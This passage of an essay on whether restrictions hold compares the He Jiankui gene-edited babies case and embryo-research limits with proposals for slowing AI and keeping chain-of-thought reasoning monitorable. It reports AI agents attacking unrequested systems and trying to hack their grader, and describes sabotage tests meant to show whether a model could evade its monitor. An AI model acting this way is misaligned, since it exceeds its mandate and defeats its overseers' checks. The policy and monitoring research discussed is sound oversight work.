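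By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, had made gene-edited babies look possible. That April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, chaired the organising committee. The committee said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad societal consensus about the proposed use. It didn't explain how to measure that consensus, and it had no power to punish anyone.

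He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, had trained at Rice and Stanford and founded companies. From 2017 he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team edited their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most HIV strains use to enter cells. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project, and He Jiankui announced in an online video that twin girls had been born. Three days later he defended the work at a second international summit, in Hong Kong. Another woman in the trial gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

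The medical case for editing the embryos was poor, because clinics can already wash a man's sperm so that he doesn't pass HIV to his child. The editing also failed to give either twin the natural mutation that protects some people against HIV, and one twin appears to have kept a normal copy of the gene.

China's 2003 guidelines forbade starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo but carried no criminal penalty. Investigators later found that the team had forged an ethics approval. It had also sent other people to take blood tests in place of the men with HIV, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment.

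Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan or suspected it. Stephen Quake, who had supervised him at Stanford, heard of the idea in 2016 and of the pregnancy in 2018. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, learned of the project early in 2018 and told him it was a bad idea. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, heard about the pregnancy by email that April. Mello disapproved and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser for months. None of them raised a public alarm. Stanford later cleared its own researchers of misconduct. The norm against editing babies was strong enough that these scientists objected in private, but it needed them to speak up to have much effect, and nobody had told them whom to report the project to.

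After the work became public, more than 120 Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment crazy. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019, and on 30 December that year a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China also changed its law. Since January 2021, its civil code has required research on human genes and embryos to respect the law and ethics. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a criminal offence, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

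Many other countries already prohibited such work. A 2020 survey of policies in 106 countries by the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed such pregnancies.

In March 2019, 18 people, including Baylis and Paul Berg, also called for a formal moratorium in *Nature*. Berg had asked for the pause on recombinant DNA 45 years earlier. They suggested that governments pledge not to allow such pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted other countries. Governments did not take this up. In May 2025, three organisations representing the scientists and companies behind gene and cell therapies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Their members mostly treat patients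 whose children will not inherit the changes, so a scandal over gene-edited babies could hurt them even though they had gained nothing from that work.

By then, investors had started to pay for the forbidden work, or at least for the research leading up to it. Manhattan Genomics launched in New York in 2025, and that October the San Francisco company Preventive announced it had raised nearly $30 million. Preventive's backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman. Both companies say they want to prevent inherited disease and will start with laboratory research. They can't lawfully go further in the United States, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since late 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in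 the United Arab Emirates. By the end of 2025, neither company had announced a pregnancy.

### How much one breach proves

Somebody with the skill and a motive broke the restriction within three years of the summit statement, as the pessimists would predict. But they would also predict imitators, because CRISPR is cheap and there are thousands of fertility clinics. As of the end of 2025, nobody had confirmed another birth of a gene-edited baby.

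In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said publicly that he wanted to edit embryos so that deaf couples could have hearing children. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and proposed new experiments on embryos the next year, but promised not to implant any. These cases are slight evidence that punishment and official disapproval can work.

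The record since 2018 is still less impressive than it looks. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can more easily test several embryos and implant a healthy one. In 2020 three laboratories also found that CRISPR could delete or scramble large pieces of chromosomes in embryos, a risk that would deter sensible doctors. And a breach might not come to light. The world learned about the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted to tell people, whereas a private clinic with a paying customer would have good reason to keep quiet. Some clinics were apparently interested. One in Dubai wrote to him within days of the announcement to ask whether he taught a course in editing embryos.

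The new companies are a better test of whether restrictions give way when the forbidden work is profitable. Few couples need editing to avoid a disease, but many more might pay for a child who was taller, cleverer or less likely to develop heart disease. So far investors have funded open research, and the founders talk about proving the method safe. This looks more like pressure to loosen the restriction than an attempt to evade it, and a company that expects to get it loosened in five years has less reason to break it now. Moving the work to a permissive country, however, would be evasion in the sense used here.

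He Jiankui also had less to fear from rivals than an AI developer does. If another team had edited a baby first, he would have lost some glory, but he would not have gone out of business. Nor would China have become weaker if an American clinic had been first. In AI, the fear of being overtaken is a large part of the temptation to break restrictions.

### The incentive condition

We can put these considerations into one inequality. Suppose a developer thinks only about its own gains and losses. It keeps a restriction if

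*pL* + *M* ≥ *B* + *qD*

The left side is the developer's expected loss from breaking the restriction. *p* is the chance of discovery, *L* is the loss if discovered, and *M* is the loss even if no outsider finds out, such as from guilt or staff leaving. The right side is what the developer gains by breaking the restriction. *B* is the direct gain, *q* is the chance that a rival breaks the restriction, and *D* is the loss from being overtaken by that rival. *qD* counts as a reason to break the restriction because a developer that also breaks it is assumed not to fall behind.

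The numbers below are illustrative. In every row *M* = 0, *B* = 10 and *D* = 20.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *q* | Cost of breaking | Gain from breaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks, small penalty | 0.2 | 30 | 0.5 | 6 | 20 | Breaks |
| Better checks, larger penalty | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 20 | Keeps |
| Weak checks, but the rival is sure to comply | 0.2 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Breaks |
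| Better checks, small penalty | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | Breaks |
| Better checks, small penalty, and the rival will probably comply | 0.5 | 30 | 0.2 | 15 | 14 | Keeps |

The third row shows that a promise between rivals is not enough. Even a developer that trusts its rival completely will break the restriction, because the direct gain is still larger than the expected penalty. In the last two rows, better checks fail when the rival is as likely as not to break the restriction, but succeed when there is also an agreement that the rival will probably keep.

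The rival is making the same calculation, so *q* depends on what each developer expects of the other. With the better checks and the small penalty, a developer keeps the restriction as long as *q* is no more than 0.25. Two such developers could both comply for years or both break the restriction in the first month, depending on what they believed at the start. The outcome also depended on expectations in the middle row of Grace's table. Expectations stop mattering only if the expected penalty is less than 10, in which case both developers break the restriction, or at least 30, in which case both comply.

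*M* might be fairly large in AI, because a frontier developer can't build much without skilled staff, who would know about a breach even if nobody else did. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A developer that quietly dropped a safety promise would presumably lose some of these people. But employees with valuable shares also have a reason to stay, and people who disapprove often say nothing in public, as in the case of the twins.

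The model leaves out a lot, and it relies on the loss the developer expects, which may be quite wrong. He Jiankui meant to reveal his work, so *p* was close to 1, and *L* turned out to include prison. He went ahead anyway, apparently because he expected admiration, which he had hired an American publicist to help him get. Heavier penalties would not have deterred him unless he believed they applied to him.

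It also treats a company as one person, when its founders, investors and engineers may want different things. It takes the restriction as fixed, although a powerful developer may find it cheaper to lobby for a weaker rule. And it leaves out harm to everyone else and the chance that the forbidden system destroys the developer along with its rivals. Grace's whole argument depends on that last possibility. Including it would make breaking the restriction less attractive, but only to developers who believed in the danger and thought their own restraint would reduce it.

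### Amodei's change of mind

By September, Amodei was arguing for a slower pace, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had also tried to hack into the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

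He also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners asked for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive or scheme in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little about such behavior by studying them. Researchers could learn a lot from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his three-part plan, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

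For that last part Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes:

1. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. A harder one would have countries test models before release for risks in areas like cybersecurity and biology, possibly through a global standards body.
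3. Harder still would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The inequality may explain why they come in this order. A government gains very little by letting its companies' models help people make biological weapons, so *B* is small and even weak checks might be enough. Testing takes time and might reveal secrets. A speed limit restricts what each side hopes will put it ahead.

Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, limiting the possible destruction but leaving each country its deterrent. In the model, an agreement lowers *q* because each side has less reason to think that the other is racing. A speed limit may also be easier to accept than a ban because each side gives up less.

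American companies showed some sign of this. Within days Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed that development needed to slow down, and Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too. This suggests that developers may be racing partly because they expect everyone else to. But agreeing in public is easy, and ABC News noted that competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump were still obstacles to slowing down.

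### Why AI is harder to cap than missiles

The missile treaties worked partly because they limited things each side could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which each could count from satellites. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that this "count-and-cap" method doesn't suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and skilled people. A defender of Amodei could answer that governments can count some of these inputs, especially chips. Counting chips might support a limit on computing power, but it would not reveal how quickly a company was using its existing chips to improve its models.

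A country may also gain more by cheating on a speed limit than on a missile cap. A few hidden missiles add little to an arsenal that is already large enough to deter an attack. But suppose two countries agree that their AI systems may double in capability at most once a year, and one of them secretly doubles every six months. Its systems would be twice as capable as its rival's after one year, and four times as capable after two. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether capability would compound like this. If it did, *B* would grow the longer the cheating went unnoticed.

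The missile treaties also kept the two sides roughly equal, whereas a shared speed limit on AI would preserve an American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China in order to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants to keep the limits on chip exports while seeking cooperation, so he would be asking China to slow down and to stay short of chips as well. China might accept that if it feared losing control of AI more than coming second.

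Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

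This is the best answer to Anthropic's objection to a lone pause. Lifland proposes the pause as an opening offer, which the side making it can withdraw. It would use up some of the American lead, and more of it the longer the talks last. But if each side is racing because it expects the other to, one of them has to give the other a reason to change its mind, and a visible pause would probably be more convincing than an essay.

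Others doubt that Amodei is the right person to propose the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone down equally. That doesn't make the rules bad, but it is a reason for somebody else to write them. Karpf also rejects the idea that any future for AI is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Governments can therefore partly determine *B* and *L* in the inequality.

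Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic helps to create the race it complains about, because its attempt to build superintelligence first induces others to try too. Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the acceleration is the larger effect, a company that joins the race to make it safer raises both *q* and *D* for everyone else.

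### What changed in Amodei's position

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats Amodei's September essay as a reversal, since he had dismissed a slowdown in January and was now asking companies for a voluntary one. Puel adds that Amodei's company was the first AI company to commit to acting without waiting for the others, although the steps it promised were modest.

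The reversal was real but smaller than this suggests. The January essay had already allowed for using a lead over China to slow down slightly. By September, Amodei wanted developers to start slowing down without waiting to see whether chip controls had worked, and he now thought a speed limit was worth proposing to China. But he made clear that pacing did not mean halting model training. In November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he still wanted to deny China chips. He did say that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be made safe.

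Anthropic has since held back a little voluntarily. Besides the 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors clearly didn't panic about the delay.

They may have noticed how little the company was giving up. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would be enough to complete recursive self-improvement. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe option was to stop. After seeing the actual numbers, he raised the slower speed in his comparison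 from 50 to 85.

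## The view that developers should answer for results, not designs

Optimists and pessimists about restraint usually discuss rules against building something. A third group would let developers build whatever they like, provided they show that the finished model passes a stated test, or at least tell outsiders what their own tests found. On this view, a model may reason in English or in long lists of numbers if its developer can still tell when it misbehaves. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA had some of this flexibility, since they allowed riskier experiments in more secure laboratories.

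### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a proposal of this kind in 2026, when he was looking for a good way to restrict neuralese and training that puts pressure on what a model writes in its chain of thought. He suggested that companies agree to use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without their monitors catching it. The agreement wouldn't directly restrict either neuralese or that kind of training.

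In such a test, the model must do an ordinary job and also a harmful second job without being noticed, while a monitor of similar ability watches. The testers try hard to get the model to succeed, to find out whether it could get away with sabotage even if it would never attempt any in normal use. The monitor may use any interpretability techniques (methods of working out what a model's internal numbers represent) that the company uses in practice. Developers already run related tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of them and reported that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone.

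Hubinger starts from the risk reports that AI companies publish. He thinks their most important argument is that current models can't carry out difficult sabotage without discussing it in their chain of thought, where a monitor would see it. Opaque reasoning is dangerous mainly because it would undermine this argument. Most people who are relaxed about opaque reasoning deny that it would do so. Some expect interpretability to become good enough to replace reading the chain of thought. Others think that grading a model's reasoning as well as its answers would make it write more of that reasoning down. Both are predictions about monitoring, so a company that believes them should expect to pass the test.

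He didn't ask for a full ban at first. Companies might begin by jointly stating that nobody should use models that fail, or by calling on governments to legislate.

### What a ban on designs would miss

Models can become harder to monitor without any change in architecture. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Yet no frontier developer has confirmed that it uses an architecture built to reason without text. Larger models can also do more in a single pass, before they write anything. A ban on opaque recurrence would cover none of this, but a company whose model failed Hubinger's test would have to act whatever the cause.

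A ban could also remain in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. Researchers might one day learn more from a model's internal numbers than from its text, and developers would then be giving up a more efficient design to protect an inferior monitoring tool. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a September 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call what developers give up to keep models monitorable the "monitorability tax".

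Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would lose by keeping AI reasoning readable. The IAPS team informally asked some technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time AI matched people at most work. The median guess was ten times, but the guesses varied enormously. One team member thought neuralese would probably win out if it were more than about three times as efficient as readable reasoning. The same person also worried that if companies followed a design restriction for a few years and then abandoned it, they would have large amounts of computing power to use on the newly permitted designs, and capabilities might jump suddenly. Under a restriction on results, developers could adopt such designs gradually as monitoring improved.

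Finally, a developer that fails Hubinger's test can regain permission by strengthening its monitors or undoing whatever made the model harder to monitor. A result restriction therefore gives a company a commercial reason to learn to monitor a design, since its next model may depend on it, while a ban on the design gives it none. The standard also gets stricter as models become more capable, because they need more capable monitors. Even Hubinger's main critic saw this as an advantage over a fixed capability ceiling, which the critic doubted companies would accept.

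Some evidence suggests that developers could repair a model without starting again. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's eventual output. They and their colleagues tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. However, these models had become harder to monitor because of how researchers had trained them, so the result doesn't show that extra training could make up for an architecture that lets a model reason without text.

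Another participant in the exchange asked how anyone could rely on monitoring after it had failed in recent incidents. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running. A model could therefore pass the test and still cause harm because the company hadn't switched the monitor on. A workable restriction on results would have to cover the monitoring a company does as well as the monitoring it can do.

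### Why a test may come too late

The critic preferred a promise not to train neuralese models, at least while companies are competing so closely. By the time a company tests a finished model, many of its staff have spent months working on it and have strong reasons to want it used. They can dispute whether the testers tried too hard, or whether the results say much about how the company will use the model. The critic expected this dispute to recur with every new model, and the decision to lean towards deployment each time.

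The incentive inequality from the gene-editing comparison, *pL* + *M* ≥ *B* + *qD*, shows why timing matters. With better checks and the larger penalty, breaking a restriction cost a developer 25 and gained it 20, so the developer complied. Half of that gain was *B*, the direct benefit of the forbidden design. Now suppose the model fails a test after it has been trained, and training a replacement would cost another 10. *B* rises to 20 and the total gain from ignoring the result rises to 30, so the developer breaks the restriction. If the developer could instead keep its design and pass by spending 3 on better monitoring, *B* would be only 3 and the total gain 13, so it would comply. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the dispute depends on what it costs a developer to honestly fix a model that fails.

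The critic thought a company would probably do a little extra training and declare the problem solved, because repeating a training run or going back to an older architecture is extremely expensive. Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that extra training might sometimes solve the problem, but somebody under the same pressure to deploy would still have to judge whether it had worked.

The critic's second argument was that tests cover only the misbehaviour somebody has thought to test for. A person reading a chain of thought may notice something nobody was looking for. Tests also arrive late. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a Google model with a property that matters for monitoring, which outsiders didn't know about at release because nobody had yet published the relevant test. A company could have met every existing standard with that model and still misjudged how well it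 could monitor the model.

Some researchers also fear that neuralese would make a model more likely to scheme, that is, to pursue its own aims while hiding them. Hubinger's test doesn't address this because it measures only whether a model could get away with sabotage.

Hubinger's side made the good point that it is easier to get a new design removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring than to argue against it beforehand on theory alone. The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted it would come soon enough, because a new architecture might make little difference to the first model that used it while speeding up the growth of unwritten reasoning from one generation to the next.

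For example, suppose the length of problem a model can solve without writing anything grows by 20% per generation under the old design and 40% under the new one. The new design is ahead by 17% after one generation, 36% after two and 59% after three. Tests that can detect only a difference of 50% or more would miss the gap until the third generation. By then the company may have organised much of its research around the new design. The critic therefore wanted to settle the matter before companies had invested heavily, much as biologists tried to do with mirror bacteria.

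This is a strong argument for deciding early, but not necessarily for a ban. Companies could avoid much of the sunk cost by testing small prototypes before committing to a full training run. These tests would miss harm that appeared only in large models or after several generations, and in that case only a design restriction would come in time. But a design restriction needs a definition, and the participants also disagreed about how precise one could be. One thought that mathematics could precisely define the most dangerous architectures, while another expected any rule about neuralese to be too vague to enforce consistently.

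### Requiring disclosure instead

Requiring developers to publish their evidence is a weaker form of result restriction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this requirement has to come first, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Until researchers have better methods, an auditor's certification that a model meets a safety standard may be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

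Hubinger's critic liked disclosure for a different reason. A pass mark encourages a company to choose whichever method produces a pass. A company that only has to publish its results, with a third party approving its methods and seeing the full data, has less to gain from skewing those results. The company can also include tests that are informative but too unreliable to base a pass mark on.

The existing proposals differ greatly in how much they would require. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended only that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Tomek Korbak said that most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but he saw no significant downside to developing measures of monitorability and using them when deciding how to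 train and deploy models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) went a little further that January. The forum is an industry body that several frontier developers founded, and it recommended four norms. Companies should:

- publish tests of how well outsiders can monitor their models;
- avoid training a model to make its reasoning look nice;
- prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight;
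- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The second and third norms apply only "all else equal", and the forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. It illustrates the fourth norm with an easy case, in which a company might turn down a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much harder to read. If neuralese were ten times as efficient, a company could adopt it and still claim to have followed the advice, because all else would not be equal.

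Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) described a "tentative industry consensus" that chains of thought are worth preserving. That month, Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented the first version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). To check whether companies were acting on this consensus, they asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and to report four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Bearman's November update makes access a fifth indicator and expands it to include details of the architecture, because a model can keep writing out its reasoning while depending on the text less and less.

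The update also repeats an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, based on what they had published up to mid-October. All three got the same marks.

| Indicator | What a developer would provide | Disclosure by all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
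| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that full reporting is feasible, because at least one company has reported on every indicator. This is somewhat generous, since no company fully disclosed four of the five. The companies also define the indicators differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Davies and Bearman want more standardisation, but this will be difficult to achieve because they also want developers to choose their own tests, partly so that developers can't tune their models to one particular test.

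Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is more demanding. Redwood, a research group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, published it on 10 September. It would give companies three duties:

1. They would regularly report how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, perhaps measured by opaque serial depth, and have outsiders verify the figures. The outsiders wouldn't necessarily have to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements.
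2. They would share their evidence about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run experiments of their own and publish their findings.
3. They would publish a policy that identifies which architectures could make monitoring harder, what evidence would clear such an architecture, and how the company weighs performance against monitoring.

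The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes never meant for release. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon a bad architecture more easily at that stage, which addresses some of the critic's worry about sunk cost. The third duty also helps, because a company that has already said what evidence it would accept will find it harder to lower the standard when a promising model falls short. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into the suspect architectures, so that outsiders can object before a company commits to a design.

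Even with all of this, the company would make the final decision. Davies and Bearman accept that a developer could report falling scores and do nothing about them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after disclosing that it was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. Disclosure would give critics, customers and governments information to act on, but it wouldn't ensure that they acted.

Delaney and colleagues at IAPS write that if the monitorability tax is low, companies could simply agree among themselves to keep their models monitorable. If the tax is higher, a government could require this by law for sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models that fall short. A government that feared this would drive development abroad might need an international agreement. Whatever the tax turns out to be, the IAPS team recommends that developers publish monitorability results with each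 model, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case readable reasoning disappears anyway.

### Combining the two kinds of restriction

Hubinger's critic ended by asking whether companies could commit to both the test and a restriction on architecture. If they agreed not to train neuralese models, fewer finished models would fail the test for reasons that were expensive to fix. The agreement would also give interpretability researchers more time. But companies would bear the full monitorability tax for as long as the restriction lasted, so if the tax is high, the combination would be harder to keep than the test alone.

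Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have proposed another combination, which Davies and Bearman summarise. Companies would keep to architectures with readable reasoning, through their own commitments or possibly regulation. Much as under a licensing rule, a developer that wanted to depart from these architectures would have to show that monitoring didn't suffer. If the evidence were inconclusive, it would have to keep the old design. This addresses the critic's fear that weak evidence will always favour the new design, although regulators or rival companies would still need to judge the developer's case.

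Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together and let each other see all their AI research. If either country disliked what it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. According to Cotra (2026), *Total research transparency would be nice*, this implies extreme access, with every AI researcher able to see or run more or less anything that any other could. The countries wouldn't need to decide in advance which designs were dangerous, but companies would have to give up nearly all their trade secrets.

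In the original exchange, the critic tentatively preferred Hubinger's test to having no commitment on monitoring, and conceded that evidence of harm would make a design easier to stop. Hubinger acknowledged that the trickiest part would be deciding how hard testers should push a model to succeed. He also accepted that his rule is in some sense a limit on capability, because a company whose monitors fall behind its models would have to stop using the new models until the monitors catch up.

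## Can forbidden research be defined? Embryo research and dangerous pathogens

The dispute over whether a rule could define neuralese matters because even people who mean to obey a vague rule can't tell what it forbids, and people who don't want to obey it can claim that they have. Biologists have worked under both clear and vague rules. Since the 1980s, embryologists have worked under a 14-day limit, which anyone can check by counting days. Since 2012, virologists have worked under a series of restrictions on making pathogens more dangerous, and they still argue about which experiments those restrictions cover.

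### The 14-day limit

In 1978 doctors in England delivered Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, and researchers soon had spare embryos to study. The British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. In 1984 the committee proposed allowing researchers to keep an embryo alive for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to keep one longer. At about 14 days, a faint line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. After this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this stage as the start of an individual.

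The committee knew that embryos develop gradually and that it could have defended an earlier or later day. But the majority thought a definite limit would reassure the public, and a number of days was about as definite as a limit could be. Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

Parliament adopted the proposal in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. No research licence can let scientists keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared. People might disagree about whether a streak is visible, so the Act treats it as present after 14 days at the latest, not counting time in a freezer. Anyone who exceeds the limit risks up to ten years in prison.

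Other countries copied the 14-day limit. Australia, Canada, Spain and Sweden put it into law, and China and India put it into official guidelines. In the United States, Congress restricts federal money for embryo research but doesn't ban the work, and professional guidelines set the same limit. A few countries are stricter, including Switzerland, which stops research at seven days, and Germany, which forbids researchers to destroy embryos at all.

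For three decades this rule stopped almost nobody, because embryos in the laboratory usually died after about a week and none had lasted much beyond nine days. We can therefore infer very little from the absence of breaches before 2016 about whether embryologists would keep to the limit. The rule did, however, help persuade Parliament to permit embryo research when many members wanted to ban it.

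In May 2016 two teams, one at Cambridge and one at Rockefeller University in New York, reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Both ended their experiments because of the 14-day limit, though no federal law would have punished the New York team for continuing.

Since then the rule has had a real test. Two Chinese teams kept monkey embryos alive for about 20 days in 2019, so laboratories could probably keep human embryos alive past day 14 too. Embryologists have a strong reason to try, because the body plan forms in the third and fourth weeks and many pregnancies fail around then. But a secret breach would bring a scientist little credit, because no journal would publish the experiment. No laboratory has reported exceeding the limit, which amounts to about a decade of real compliance by the small number of laboratories able to do the work.

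In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries and funders follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and didn't set a new limit. It asked national academies, funders and regulators to discuss the matter with the public, and suggested that a special review could approve longer experiments one at a time where the public broadly supported them and the law allowed them. The change didn't affect countries with the limit in their statutes.

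The society's change counts as erosion because the 14-day rule was never a moratorium that would end once a condition was met. But the society published its reasons and left the decision to each country, and scientists kept to the old limit in the meantime. People who trusted the rule could object before anything happened, which they couldn't have done if a laboratory had simply gone to day 20. Critics still had a fair complaint about the timing, because scientists had accepted the limit without much difficulty while they couldn't reach it, and their main international society gave it up five years after they could.

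The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's embryo regulator did the same in late 2024. By 28 days researchers would have seen the body plan form, and they can study later stages in tissue from terminated pregnancies. Both bodies want another fixed number, which the legislature in each country would have to approve. A clear rule doesn't seem to be protected from change, but its clarity makes the change easy to see and to vote on.

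### What counts as an embryo

Lawyers have argued about what "embryo" means in the 14-day rule, not about the number of days. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Seven years later, the scientists who made Dolly the sheep showed that an embryo could develop from an egg that no sperm had fertilised. An anti-abortion group took the government to court, and in November 2001 a judge agreed that cloned human embryos fell outside the Act. That left human cloning unregulated in Britain, and within weeks Parliament passed the ban on placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Higher courts later overturned the ruling, holding that Parliament had meant to cover all live human embryos.

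Embryo models raise the same problem in a harder form. Researchers make them from stem cells, without eggs or sperm, and the cells arrange themselves into something that resembles an embryo. In 2021 two teams made models of an embryo about five days old. Australia's licensing committee decided that one of these, made in Melbourne, was legally an embryo, so work on it needed a licence. British regulators have not treated such models as embryos, and Britain's 14-day limit does not apply to them.

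A limit counted in days doesn't work well for embryo models. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a model that resembled a 14-day embryo after only about eight days of growth. A model can skip early stages, so its age is a poor guide to how far it has developed. Age was a good measure of development only while every embryo began with fertilisation and grew at roughly the same speed.

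Using an embryo model to study the third week of development might evade the rule, or it might be what the rule's supporters want, if models spare real embryos. Which is true depends on how closely the model resembles an embryo, and scientists don't agree on how to measure that. The stem cell society's 2025 guidelines therefore set no day limit for models. They require a committee to review each project and its end point, and they forbid putting a model into a womb or growing it until it might survive.

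### Gain-of-function research since 2012

Rules on gain-of-function research depend much more heavily on judgement. The table gives the main restrictions in order.

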